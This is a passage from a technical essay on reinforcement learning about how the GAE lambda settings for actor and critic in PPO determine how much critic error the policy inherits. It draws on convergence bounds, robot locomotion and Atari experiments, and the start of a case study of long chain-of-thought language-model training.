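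The critic lambda affects how quickly the critic corrects its error on path B. Suppose the path has 100 transitions, the actor lambda is 0.95, and the critic stores a separate prediction for every state and fits its targets exactly in each round. With a critic lambda of 1, every target on B is 0.8, and one round removes the error. With a critic lambda of 0, each state's target is the prediction for the next state, so the first round corrects only the last state, the second round corrects the one before it, and the actor keeps preferring B for 90 rounds. With a critic lambda of 0.95, the actor stops preferring B after five rounds.

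Kearns and Singh prove a general version for discounts below 1 in *"Bias-Variance" Error Bounds for Temporal Difference Updates*. After each round, the critic's largest error is at most κ times its previous largest error, plus a noise term that shrinks with more data. κ is also the critic weight that limits how much error the actor inherits, so if actor and critic share a high λ, it limits both the error the critic carries over and the error the actor inherits. The proof assumes fresh trajectories from every state in every round, but the actor would gradually stop supplying these if the critic underrated A instead of overrating B.

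The actor can also be slow to switch back after the critic has recovered. With two actions, the expected gradient is proportional to the product of their probabilities. That product is 0.25 at the start and 0.0099 once the actor takes B 99% of the time, so the actor begins switching back about 25 times more slowly. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) describes a related problem, "committal" behaviour, in which a policy settles early on one action because it keeps sampling and reinforcing it. A low baseline encourages this by making any action the actor tries look better than average. Some of the policies in the paper's experiments converged on a worse action.

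### When more data does not help

The count of rounds assumed a separate prediction for every state. Penedones, Vincent and colleagues (2018) point out in *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks* that one-step bootstrapping eventually reaches the true values in that case. But a neural network shares its parameters across states, so it may blur a sharp difference between neighbouring ones. To test this, they used two rooms separated by a wall, with a reward in only one of them. A network trained on sampled returns made errors close to the wall. With one-step targets, the overestimate spread through much of the room without the reward. A path through that room would be overrated for many steps in a row, like path B.

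*A Counterexample to Temporal Differences Learning* (Bertsekas, 1995) gives an extreme case with a chain of 50 states and unlimited data. The critic has one adjustable number, $w$, and predicts the remaining cost from state $i$ as $i \times w$. In one version, every step costs 1 except the first, which costs −49, so the true cost from state 49 is 49. λ = 1 finds the best fit, which predicts about 46 for that state. At λ = 0, the critic is fitted to the cost of each step separately, so the one large negative cost outweighs the other 49 steps and the prediction for the same state is about −47.

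A critic may also lack the information it needs. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) solves a small control problem in which the actor must hold a visible variable near zero while a hidden variable keeps pushing it. With one-step bootstrapping, the critic attributes the lasting effect of these pushes to the visible variable. The curvature of its predicted cost is then about fifteen times too large, and the actor overreacts. Following the average update, the actor settles on a policy whose cost is 35% higher than that of the best policy available to it, even though the critic always learns from the current policy's data.

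Raising λ for both actor and critic fixes this only near the top of the range. The excess cost is still about a third at λ = 0.95 and falls below 2% at 0.99. PPO runs with neural networks matched the calculation fairly closely, with a median cost of 0.3175 at λ = 0.9 and 0.2338 at 0.99, against a best possible 0.2196. Letting the networks see the last 32 observations made no difference. The safe value of λ also depended on the task, as it depends on path length in the fork. At λ = 0.97, the calculated excess was 30% in the standard problem and 4% when the hidden variable's influence faded twice as fast. This is a single artificial task, but the critic's persistent error, its cause and its effect on the actor are all known exactly.

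Correction of the critic's errors can also stall when the critic learns mostly from its own predictions. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) trained networks on a "combination lock", a row of up to 4,096 states in which one wrong action sends the agent back to the start. Networks trained on one-step targets and networks trained on 64-step targets matched their own targets about equally well, but the one-step networks' predictions were much further from the true values, and their errors grew with distance from the end. Larger networks gave little or no improvement. These experiments used Q-learning on fixed datasets, so they are relevant only to the critic in PPO.

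Qi and colleagues saw a similar mismatch in PPO-style training of a language model. With a critic lambda of 0.99, the critic soon accounted for nearly all the variation in its targets, but the actor's training remained unstable. The close fit was little evidence that the critic was accurate, because the targets included the critic's own earlier predictions. Setting the critic lambda to 1 made training steadier, even with the actor lambda still at 0.99.

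### What λ = 1 costs in samples

In the fork, λ = 1 always favors A, but it also exposes the actor to noise in the rewards. Suppose we add independent noise with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 to the reward at every transition. The true values don't change, but over 100 transitions the noise in the return has a standard deviation of 1.0, five times the gap between the paths. For the gap to reach two standard errors on paths of $n$ transitions, the actor needs $2n$ episodes on each path, which is 20 episodes for 10 transitions and 200 for 100. A lower λ gives less weight to the later, noisy rewards. The table shows the number of episodes needed per path at 100 transitions.

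| λ | Critic exact | Critic overrates B by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 21 | never |
| 0.99 | 88 | never |
| 0.999 | 182 | 311 |
| 1 | 200 | 200 |

With an exact critic, λ = 0.95 needs about a tenth of the data that λ = 1 needs. With the faulty critic, λ = 0.95 leads the actor to the wrong choice, and more data makes that choice more certain. At λ = 0.999, the actor makes the right choice even with the faulty critic, but it needs more episodes than at λ = 1 because the inherited error narrows the gap between the estimates faster than the lower λ removes noise. Lowering λ slightly from 1 saves data only if the critic overrates B by less than 0.1, which is half the true gap.

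The number of attempts that sampled returns require can grow much faster than this. *The Variance of Thought* (2026) analyses a series of forks where any wrong choice leads to a return of 0 and choosing correctly at every fork earns 1. If the actor chooses correctly 90% of the time, about one attempt in 38,000 gets through 100 forks, and the number of attempts needed to estimate an early choice grows exponentially with the number of forks that remain. The paper therefore recommends a learned critic or another bootstrapped estimate. But the two branches of the first fork then differ in value by only about 0.00003, and a critic with errors larger than that can easily rank them in the wrong order.

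Kearns and Singh suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it as the critic improves, because in their bounds a high λ reduces the initial error fastest but leaves more noise at the end. Cheng and colleagues, whose heuristic is fixed, start with a low λ and raise it. Which schedule suits a PPO critic depends on whether its errors shrink with training. If the critic keeps overrating B, lowering λ will eventually lead the actor to prefer the worse path.

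## Robot locomotion: the first measurements of lambda

In the fork example, we know the true value of every state, so we can calculate which λ leads the actor down the worse path. Nobody knows the true values for a running robot, so the first experiments on λ compared settings by how well the robots learned. Schulman and colleagues ran these experiments in 2015, two years before PPO, using trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update may change the policy.

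### Four tasks

The simplest task was cart-pole, in which a cart moves back and forth to keep a pole upright. The others used 3D robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. A two-legged robot and a four-legged robot learned to run, and the two-legged one also learned to stand up from lying on its back. Its state had 33 dimensions, and each action set ten joint torques for 0.01 seconds. Episodes lasted at most 2,000 steps.

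| Task | Runs per setting | Steps per batch | γ | Result for λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 21 | up to 20,000 | best at 0.96–0.99 | best at 0.92–0.99 |
| Biped running | 9 | 50,000 | best at 0.99–0.995 | best at 0.96–0.99 |
| Quadruped running | 5 | 200,000 | 0.995 | 0.96 best |
| Biped standing up | 5 | 200,000 | 0.995 | 0.96 and 1 about equal |

Each run of the last two tasks took about four hours on a 32-core machine, so Schulman and colleagues compared only λ = 0, λ = 0.96 and a version without a critic, which used the batch's average return at each time step as its baseline. In the standing-up task, a critic always helped. They also report that λ = 1, which they don't list among the settings for this task, did about as well as 0.96. Perhaps noise mattered less in this task because the reward depended on the height of the robot's head at every step and each batch contained at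 least 100 episodes, but they didn't test this explanation.

"High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation" concluded that a λ between 0.9 and 0.99 usually works best. The best λ was well below the best γ, which the paper attributed to λ causing far less bias than γ when the critic is reasonably accurate.

The critic still has a lot of influence at these settings. Within the best range for the running biped, the critic weight κ goes from about 0.50 (γ and λ both 0.99) to 0.89 (γ = 0.995, λ = 0.96). The biped learned a fast, stable gait anyway, which suggests that most of the critic's errors either affected the available actions alike or varied enough from state to state to average out.

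The exact ranges are uncertain. The cart-pole range comes partly from performance after only 20 updates, which favors settings that learn quickly. The main problem with the robot ranges is the small number of runs. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark of simulated robots, measured the uncertainty in average scores on its own eight tasks. The 95% confidence interval extended about 40% of the mean to either side with three runs, and 22% with five. *CRAX* used different tasks and algorithms, but a modest difference between two curves averaged over five runs could easily be due to chance.

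### Why one step was not enough

Schulman and colleagues found the bias at λ = 0 "prohibitively large". The short time step, 0.01 seconds, helps explain why. Suppose a robot earns a reward of about 1 per step, so that at γ = 0.99 a typical state is worth about 100. A torque that raises the reward by 10% for the next ten steps has an advantage of roughly 1. At λ = 0, the advantage estimate includes only the first of those ten rewards directly, and the rest must come from the critic's prediction for the next state. If the critic's errors in the states that follow two different torques differ by 1% of the total value, they can cancel the whole advantage.

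With λ = 0.96 and γ = 0.99, the estimate draws on real rewards over about 20 steps, or a fifth of a second. In this example, most of the torque's effect would appear within that time. An effect that took several seconds to appear would still reach the actor mainly through the critic.

### A critic trained on full returns

The critic in these experiments learned from full sampled returns, whatever λ the actor used. In the terms used for PPO, the critic lambda was always 1, and only the actor lambda varied. The two were therefore separate from the start, though many PPO programs later tied them together. (Later work on Atari games and language models separates them again, an arrangement that *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) calls "decoupled GAE".)

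In the 2015 comparison, λ could affect the critic's targets only by changing the behaviour that produced the returns. This makes the comparison cleaner than many later ones. When a program uses the same λ for the advantage estimates and the critic's targets, raising it changes both the critic's errors and how much of them the actor inherits, so a better score could come from either change.

In a footnote, Schulman and colleagues say that they also tried λ-based targets for the critic and noticed no difference in performance. They give no numbers. The result is plausible for their tasks, where large batches and frequent rewards provide plenty of information for correcting the critic, but it's weak evidence for tasks with a single reward at the end.

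Their other important choice was to update the actor before the critic, because a critic that has overfitted the batch leaves the actor nothing to learn from. A partial fit weakens the signal too. Suppose the critic trains first and moves each prediction a fraction α of the way towards the return that followed:

$$V'(s_t) = V(s_t) + \alpha\left(R_t - V(s_t)\right)$$

Because $R_t = r_t + \gamma R_{t+1}$, the new TD residual is

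$$\delta'_t = r_t + \gamma V'(s_{t+1}) - V'(s_t) = (1-\alpha)\,\delta_t$$

Every advantage estimate in the batch shrinks by the same factor, at every λ. For example, if an action led to a return of 10 where the critic had predicted 8, its advantage at λ = 1 should be 2. But if α is 1, the refitted critic predicts 10 and the advantage is zero.

Even λ = 1 doesn't protect the actor if the critic trains on the batch first. Setting λ = 1 removes the critic's bias when its prediction for the current state doesn't depend on the action taken, but a critic that has already trained on the action's outcome makes predictions that do. If this shrank every advantage estimate by the same factor, it would do little harm in TRPO, which rescales its steps anyway. But a real network fits some returns more closely than others, so it would shrink some estimates more than others. Schulman and colleagues updated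 the actor before the critic. They also limited how far the critic could move in each round, to keep it from overfitting the latest batch.

### Faster at first, worse at the end

*Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (Rajeswaran, Lowrey et al., 2017) compared values of λ on a two-legged walker that moved in a vertical plane. The walker started some episodes lying on the ground, so it had to learn to get up as well as to walk. As in the 2015 experiments, the critic learned from sampled returns, and the advantages for each batch came from a critic trained only on earlier batches.

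Rajeswaran and colleagues found that lower values of λ gave faster initial progress, and they highlight 0.97 for its fast learning. Higher values, including λ = 1, gave better final performance. Their explanation is that a poor policy benefits from consistent steps even if the direction is slightly wrong, whereas a good policy needs the right direction.

The expected update is the true policy gradient plus the inherited error, which is the contribution of $B$. Suppose that early in training the true gradient has a strength of 1.0 and the inherited error has a strength of 0.1 in the opposite direction. The actor learns a tenth more slowly, which is a small drawback compared with the reduction in noise. The true gradient shrinks as the gait improves, since it is zero at the best policy. If the inherited error stays at 0.1, the two cancel when the true gradient has also fallen to 0.1, and the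 actor stops improving before it reaches the best gait.

Noise also gets worse relative to the gradient, and the algorithm that Rajeswaran and colleagues used takes a step of fixed size however weak the gradient is. This should have made λ = 1 perform worse late in training. It still finished well, so by then bias was probably harming the walker's learning more than noise was. This is only one task, though, and they didn't measure whether the critic's errors persisted. Still, the pattern supports starting with a low λ and raising it, as Cheng and colleagues did with their fixed heuristic.

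### How 0.95 became the default

When Schulman and colleagues introduced PPO in 2017, they listed λ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99 for all three of their task groups: MuJoCo robots, robots in a second simulator, Roboschool, and Atari games. In the 2015 results, a λ of 0.95 is inside the best range for cart-pole but just below the best range for the running biped.

Other researchers then copied the value of 0.95. Two years later, *Policy Optimization Through Approximate Importance Sampling* (2019) called the pair "standard values". *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) reports a search over the clipping threshold, the learning rate and several other settings, but only one value for λ. Part of the reason is the computation a search requires. *Fast Convergence of Softmax Policy Mirror Ascent* (2024) keeps 0.95 for robots and Atari, and describes a search over λ and similar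 settings as computationally infeasible for the Atari networks. *Steering Generative Reinforcement Learning into Stable Robotic Controller* (2026) still uses 0.95 for simulated humanoids.

In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues at Google trained more than 250,000 agents on five MuJoCo robots to compare over 50 design choices. To study advantage estimation, they drew 4,000 random configurations per robot and ran each three times, with λ set to 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 or 0.99. A λ of 0.9 performed well on all five robots. They recommended it over their starting value of 0.95 and added that tuning λ for each robot might bring modest gains.

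They scored each agent by its average performance over all of training, so fast learners did better than slow learners that reached the same level. Training was also short, at one or two million steps, while the running biped of 2015 had 50 million. If agents with lower λ learn faster but finish worse, as on Rajeswaran's walker, a test like this will tend to favor low values. The critic's targets also used the same λ as the actor's advantages, so the result doesn't separate λ's effect on the critic from its effect on the actor.

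Short rollouts made the choice of λ matter less. In this experiment, Andrychowicz and colleagues collected 2,048 steps per update and split them among 64, 128 or 256 parallel copies of the task, so each rollout lasted 8 to 32 steps. Rollouts therefore usually ended in a bootstrap from the critic, whatever the value of λ. The table gives the critic's total weight for the first action of a rollout at γ = 0.99.

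| Rollout length | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 steps | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 32 steps | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Unending | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0 |

With rollouts of eight steps, λ hardly changes how much the actor depends on the critic. Actions later in the rollout are closer to the final bootstrap, so they depend on it even more. The finding that 0.9 is good enough is therefore weak evidence about longer rollouts, where a high λ does reduce the critic's weight. In a separate experiment, performance fell sharply on some robots as the number of parallel environments rose, and Andrychowicz and colleagues thought the likely cause was shorter rollouts and earlier bootstrapping.

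### Reward as the only measure

These comparisons of λ all measured reward, and none tested whether an actor had learned to seek out states that its critic overrated. Inherited error would produce a poor result at λ = 0, but reward alone can't show which error the critic made or whether the actor adopted it.

Schulman and colleagues added a constant reward per step to their running tasks because the robot might otherwise have learned to end episodes as quickly as possible to avoid the penalties for effort and impact. When λ is below 1, a critic that underrates upright states by a constant amount gives the actor the same incentive to end episodes early. On a learning curve, falls caused by this error look much like falls caused by overly noisy updates. A high score doesn't show that the actor inherited no critic errors, since its gait can include a habit that the critic overrated if the habit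 reduces the reward only slightly.

In a simulator, researchers could restart the robot many times from the same state, average the returns to estimate that state's true value, and compare the estimate with the critic's prediction. They could then train the actor with the same critic at two values of λ and see whether only the lower λ draws it towards states the critic overrates.

Rajeswaran and colleagues tested behaviour away from the usual training states by pushing trained robots. Walkers that had always started upright fell over and couldn't get up, while those trained from a wider range of starting positions were more robust. The tests compared starting conditions and types of policy, not values of λ.

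### Recent results in continuous control

Schulman and colleagues expected one-step bias to cause similar trouble for a Q-function, a critic that rates an action together with a state. They acknowledged that other researchers had made such methods work with suitable tuning, but on problems with far fewer dimensions. The approach has since become common. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm, normally trains a Q-function on one-step targets, and its actor learns directly from the critic's ratings rather than from sampled rewards. *CRAX* compares SAC and PPO, with and without a safety constraint, on four simulated robot tasks over 500 million steps, and finds that neither family is consistently better. SAC reused each step of experience about 16 times. The 2015 result therefore applies to one-step estimates from a state-value critic under that training method, and other forms of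 one-step learning can work well on robots.

Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*, tested SAC with a critic that learns from λ-based targets instead of its usual ones. They ran about 27,000 training runs with randomly drawn settings on 14 tasks, including six MuJoCo-style robots. In continuous control, training the critic on stored stretches of past experience helped, but a larger λ did not within the range they sampled. This agrees with the 2015 footnote that the critic's targets made little difference on robots. The result is less informative about the actor's λ, because in the main variants the actor learns only from the critic and λ affects only how the critic learns.

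In *Generalized Advantage Estimation for Distributional Policy Gradients*, Shaik, Smereka and Wang (2025) tuned λ and γ separately for each method, including PPO, on four MuJoCo robots. They report that the best λ was always lower than the best γ, as was also found in 2015, but they don't show how performance varied with λ.

Results differed on a driving task. *MindDrive* (2025) describes a vision-language model that learns to drive in simulation with PPO. Its success rate was 48.4% at λ = 0.9, 49.0% at 0.95 and 55.1% at λ = 1. The suggested reason is that full returns help the critic learn faster when episodes are long and rewards are sparse. If that's right, the gain came at least partly from the critic's targets. The higher λ may also have helped the actor directly. A running robot receives a reward at every step, so the next 20 steps reveal a good deal about an action. But when the only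 reward is 100 steps away, λ = 0.95 gives it just 0.6% of the weight it would have at λ = 1.

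## Atari: separate lambdas for actor and critic

When a PPO program trains the critic on the advantage estimate plus the critic's existing prediction, a single λ sets both how much critic error the actor inherits and which errors the critic makes. In *DNA*, Aitchison and Sweetser (2022) call this arrangement common and cite a line in OpenAI's popular Baselines code as an example. Their algorithm, Dual Network Architecture (DNA), is a version of PPO that gives the actor and critic separate networks and separate lambdas. They tested it mainly on Atari games.

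### A target made partly of predictions

Adding $V(s_t)$ to the advantage estimate cancels the baseline, so the critic learns from the same mixture of rewards and predictions as the actor. Even if the critic fits the average targets perfectly, its error can still be κ times the previous error, as in Kearns and Singh's bound. Here κ is the critic weight at the critic lambda.

The critic's predictions for early states are also slow to reflect distant rewards. Suppose a fixed policy takes 100 transitions to reach a single reward of 1, with γ = 1. As in the fork example, the critic has a separate prediction for every state and fits its targets exactly, but here every prediction starts at zero. With a critic lambda of 0.95, the first round raises the first state's prediction to only 0.006, because nearly all of the weight in its target is on predictions that are still zero.

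| Critic lambda | Rounds until the first prediction passes 0.5 | Rounds until it passes 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 21 | 26 |
| 0.95 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

DNA's Atari runs lasted about 3,000 rounds, so a nine-round delay would hardly matter if the policy stayed the same. But the policy changes every round. Also, a network that shares parameters across states can't fit every target exactly, so some error can remain however long training runs.

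### The final error of a linear critic

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, bounded this lasting error for a linear critic, which predicts a weighted sum of fixed features of the state. Such a critic usually can't match $V^\pi$ everywhere. Let $\epsilon_{\text{fit}}$ be the smallest error that any choice of weights allows, measured as a root mean square in which states count in proportion to how often the policy visits them. At λ = 1, training converges to this best fit. At lower values it converges to different predictions, whose error satisfies

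$$\lVert V - V^\pi \rVert \;\le\; \frac{1-\gamma\lambda}{1-\gamma}\;\epsilon_{\text{fit}} \;=\; \frac{\epsilon_{\text{fit}}}{1-\kappa}$$

The proof treats training as two repeated operations. The first replaces each prediction with its average target, which shrinks the distance to the true values by at least the factor κ. The second fits the critic to those targets, and fitting can't move two sets of values further apart. Once training has converged, the two operations together leave the critic unchanged. Applied to the true values instead, they give the best fit. The distance between the final critic and the best fit is therefore at most κ times the final error. Adding $\epsilon_{\text{fit}}$, the distance from the best fit to the true values, gives

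$$\lVert V - V^\pi \rVert \le \kappa\,\lVert V - V^\pi \rVert + \epsilon_{\text{fit}}$$

and solving for the error gives the bound.

The two distances are at right angles, so Pythagoras's theorem gives a tighter bound of $\epsilon_{\text{fit}}/\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}$. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy give it in a footnote and credit V. Papavassiliou. The table shows each bound on the final error as a multiple of the best possible error.

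| | λ = 0 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99, original bound | 100 | 20.8 | 5.95 | 1.99 | 1 |
| γ = 0.99, tighter bound | 7.1 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 1.15 | 1 |
| γ = 0.999, tighter bound | 22.4 | 10.0 | 5.1 | 2.4 | 1 |

These are upper limits, and a critic at λ = 0 may do much better. If the features can represent the true values exactly, $\epsilon_{\text{fit}}$ is zero and every λ gives the right answer. But λ = 0 can also do real harm, as in Bertsekas's 50-state chain, where it reversed the sign of a prediction. As a reason to set λ below 1, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy cited many experiments since 1988 that had found faster convergence with such values.

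The theorem assumes a fixed policy with a stable long-run pattern of visits, endless experience from that policy, a discount below 1, features that don't duplicate one another, and step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate. States must also appear in the experience as often as the policy visits them. Otherwise, training can diverge when λ is below 1. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also built a nonlinear critic whose predictions diverged, but they called the example somewhat contrived and left open whether a neural network could also diverge. The theorem doesn't cover an Atari critic, because the critic is a deep network and the policy it evaluates keeps changing.

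### What an actor can reach with such a critic

In *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Konda and Tsitsiklis (2003) studied an actor that relies entirely on its critic. The critic is again linear, but it estimates $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The actor multiplies this estimate by $\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s)$ and uses no sampled rewards directly, so only the critic has a λ.

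Such an actor might be expected to inherit every error its critic makes. It doesn't if the critic lambda is 1 and the critic's features include the components of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi$. A least-squares fit leaves an error that is uncorrelated with each feature, which here means

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(Q^\pi(s,a) - \hat Q(s,a)\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s)\right] = 0$$

where $\hat Q$ is the critic's estimate. The true policy gradient is the average of $Q^\pi \nabla_\theta \log \pi$, so replacing $Q^\pi$ with $\hat Q$ leaves it unchanged. The critic may be badly wrong about individual actions, but its errors cancel in the directions in which the actor can move.

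Konda and Tsitsiklis prove that with a critic lambda of 1, the policy gradient comes arbitrarily close to zero again and again during training. In practice this usually means the actor reaches a local optimum, though not necessarily the best policy. With a lower critic lambda, the bias in the actor's average direction is at most $C(1-\lambda)$, where $C$ doesn't depend on λ. A λ close enough to 1 brings the gradient below any tolerance above zero, but we can't calculate how close it must be from the theorem, which gives no value for $C$.

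These results assume that the actor learns so much more slowly than the critic that the critic can always catch up, and that experience settles quickly into its long-run pattern under every policy the actor might adopt. The proof is for average cost per step, and Konda and Tsitsiklis say the discounted case is similar. PPO doesn't meet these conditions. Its critic is a deep network that doesn't take the action as input, and PPO updates the actor without waiting for the critic to converge.

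In *Actor-Critic Algorithms*, a shorter version from 1999, Konda and Tsitsiklis expected a λ below 1 to work better in practice, despite its weaker guarantee, because it makes the critic's parameters much less noisy.

### Measuring the noise on each side

Aitchison and Sweetser predicted that the critic would benefit from a high λ and the actor from a lower one, because errors affect the two differently. The critic's targets include its earlier predictions, so a bias in one round feeds into the next, while random errors in both directions tend to cancel. The actor's advantage estimates add noise to a policy gradient that is already very noisy.

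To compare the noise, they measured how much gradients varied between samples. If $G$ is the true gradient and Σ is the covariance of single-sample gradients, the ratio of noise to signal is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{|G|^2}}$$

The average squared length of a gradient computed from $b$ independent samples is $|G|^2 + \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)/b$. Measuring that length at batch sizes of 32 and 16,384 gives two equations that can be solved for $|G|^2$ and $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$, neither of which can be observed directly.

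On three Atari games (*Assault*, *Ms. Pac-Man* and *Yars' Revenge*), σ averaged 220.5 for the actor and 17.5 for the critic at the end of training. Averaging over $b$ independent samples divides the noise by $\sqrt{b}$. Each rollout had 128 steps from each of 128 parallel games, or 16,384 samples. Even if they were all independent, the actor's noise would be about 1.7 times as large as its true gradient, while the critic's noise would be about a seventh of its true gradient.

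They then trained DNA on the same games with several lambda values. The best setting was an actor lambda of 0.8 and a critic lambda of 0.95, which beat using either value for both. Lowering the actor lambda made the actor's gradient less noisy, as they expected, but lowering the critic lambda unexpectedly increased the critic's relative noise.

This may be because a lower critic lambda also weakens the signal. If the critic overrates every state by $c$, the average correction in its targets is only $(1-\kappa)c$. At DNA's discount of 0.999, the correction is about 2% of the error at a critic lambda of 0.95 and 0.5% at 0.8. Even if the noise fell by half at 0.8, it would double relative to the correction. Aitchison and Sweetser suggest that a critic lambda even higher than 0.95 may be appropriate. They measured noise at lambdas up to 0.9875 on a single run, but chose the critic lambda by comparing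 scores at 0.8 and 0.95.

Lowering the actor lambda from 0.95 to 0.8 gives the actor less protection against short-lived critic errors. At DNA's discount, the share of an error that enters the comparison between two actions rises from 0.05 to 0.20 if the error affects a single state and from 0.40 to 0.89 if it lasts ten steps. If the error lasts 100 steps, the share rises only from 0.98 to nearly 1. On these games, the reduction in noise apparently mattered more than the lost protection.

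### Separate networks or separate lambdas?

DNA also changes other parts of PPO. It trains the actor's network on larger mini-batches (the portions of a rollout used for single gradient steps) to average out more noise. It also adds a distillation step, which trains the actor's network to reproduce the critic's predictions through an extra output while penalizing changes to the actor's action probabilities. This lets the actor's network learn useful features from the critic.

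Aitchison and Sweetser tested how much several parts contributed on Atari-5, a set of five other games. Its score is a weighted average designed to track the median result on the full set of 57 Atari games.

| Version | Atari-5 score |
|---|---|
| Full DNA | 252 |
| Without distillation | 226 |
| Same mini-batch size for actor and critic | 195 |
| Both lambdas at 0.95 | 191 |
| Basic PPO, one network | 81 |

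Setting both lambdas to 0.95 lowered the score by 24%, the largest drop from any single change. The critic lambda was already 0.95, so this run changed only the actor lambda. Even with equal lambdas, DNA scored more than twice as much as basic PPO. That gap includes the effects of separate networks, distillation and larger mini-batches for the actor. No run changed only the number of networks, so the table doesn't show the effect of separate networks alone.

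DNA can improve on PPO without separate lambdas. In tests outside Atari, it used 0.95 for both. On simulated MuJoCo robots, it beat PPO on five of eight tasks and did about as well on the other three, over 30 runs. On Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, its average normalized score was 0.65 against 0.49 for PPO, though from one run per game and with fewer training passes for the actor.

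Separate lambdas did not help without separate networks. When Aitchison and Sweetser gave ordinary single-network PPO an actor lambda of 0.8 and a critic lambda of 0.95, its Atari-5 score fell. They had found that 0.95 worked best when they tuned PPO with a shared lambda.

A small experiment suggests why. One network learned to predict two unrelated functions, with noise added to the first function's training data. With enough noise, its predictions of the second function also got worse. Using two separate networks avoided the problem, though shallower networks showed no difference. In single-network PPO, the noisy policy gradient may damage the critic in the same way, and an actor with a low λ would then inherit more error. This explanation was not tested on Atari.

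An actor lambda of 0.8 also gave poor results on the MuJoCo robots, perhaps because small critic errors can hide the effect of a single torque. It was set back to 0.95 for those robots, so 0.8 isn't a good general default.

### How DNA compared with other algorithms

On Atari-5, DNA clearly beat PPO, even when PPO's network had twice as many channels to match DNA's total parameter count approximately. It also beat Phasic Policy Gradient, an earlier two-network variant of PPO that trains its policy network on value predictions from a large store of past experience. Changing Phasic Policy Gradient's number of training passes to resemble DNA's made little difference. On Procgen, however, Phasic Policy Gradient did better, scoring 0.75 against DNA's 0.65.

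The other comparison was with Rainbow DQN, which learns the values of actions instead of training a separate actor. DNA beat Rainbow's published scores on four of the five games, even though DNA played under harder settings, in which the game sometimes repeated the previous action instead of the chosen one. Under easier settings matched to Rainbow's, DNA beat it on all five.

On all 57 games, with one run per game, the median scores as a percentage of human performance were:

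| | Easier settings | Harder settings |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 223 | not tested |
| PPO | 224 | 155 |
| DNA | 311 | 207 |

PPO tied with Rainbow after Aitchison and Sweetser had improved PPO's settings, including reducing training to a single pass per rollout. Part of DNA's apparent advantage over older PPO results would therefore come from better tuning, but these comparisons used the tuned PPO.

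As in the robot experiments, the scores don't show how much critic error the actor inherited. The actor may have inherited an error when it repeated the same action until the game's time limit, for instance by never pressing the button to continue after losing a life in *Breakout*. Aitchison and Sweetser suggest that the agent delayed continuing because it wrongly expected a slightly negative score if it did. If that expectation came from the critic, the actor had learned to avoid a loss that the critic wrongly predicted. They added a penalty for repeating an action more than 100 times, in both PPO and DNA, and didn't report whether a different λ would have solved the problem.

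### The four combinations

For a linear critic that has converged under a fixed policy, the two effects of λ combine into one bound. Write $\kappa_a$ for the critic weight at the actor lambda and $\kappa_c$ for the same formula at the critic lambda. The root-mean-square size of the inherited error $B$ is then at most

$$\frac{\kappa_a}{\sqrt{1-\kappa_c^2}}\;\epsilon_{\text{fit}}$$

The numerator limits how much of the critic's error reaches the actor, and the denominator limits how large that error can be. The table gives the multiple of $\epsilon_{\text{fit}}$ at γ = 0.99, using 0.8 as the low λ and 0.99 as the high λ.

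| | Critic lambda 0.8 | Critic lambda 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Actor lambda 0.8 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Actor lambda 0.99 | 1.6 | 0.57 |

If the actor and critic share one λ, the only options are 3.1 and 0.57. A low λ gives the actor updates with little noise, but the critic then learns largely from its own predictions, and the actor relies heavily on them. A high λ lets real rewards correct the critic and reach the actor more directly, but it makes the actor's updates noisier, which the bound doesn't account for.

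DNA combines a low actor lambda with a higher critic lambda. In the table, this removes about two-thirds of the error the actor could inherit with two low lambdas, without exposing the actor to more noise from later rewards. The actor still depends heavily on the critic, so this works only if the critic is accurate where the actor's choices differ. Some language-model developers use a similar split with a critic lambda of 1, which trains the critic on full returns. But if the critic's network can't represent the difference between two states, even full returns can't correct it, and an actor with a low lambda will inherit the mistake.

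The reverse choice, a high actor lambda with a low critic lambda, gives the actor a poor critic, but the actor relies on it less. At an actor lambda of 1 with complete episodes, the critic is only a baseline, so training it on biased targets doesn't reduce the noise that later rewards add to the actor's updates. It can even increase the noise, because a less accurate baseline removes less of the variation in returns.

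## Long reasoning: a critic's error that shortened a model's answers

You usually can't tell from an actor's score which critic errors it inherited. A failed training run at ByteDance in early 2025 is an exception, because the critic's error had a known cause and an easily measured effect on the actor's behaviour. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports that during PPO training on competition mathematics, a language model began to solve fewer problems and write much shorter answers, although the reward did not depend on length.

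### The failed run

Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on a few dozen examples so that it would write out a long chain of thought (CoT), its step-by-step reasoning, before answering. They then ran PPO on past problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and some hard artificial ones. A rule-based verifier checked only the final answer, giving 1 if it was correct and −1 if it was wrong.

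The run followed two common practices in language-model training. It used λ = 0.95, the default from robotics and Atari experiments, for both actor and critic. It also started the critic as a copy of a reward model, a network trained to score finished responses. This seems convenient because a reward model already turns a text into a single number.

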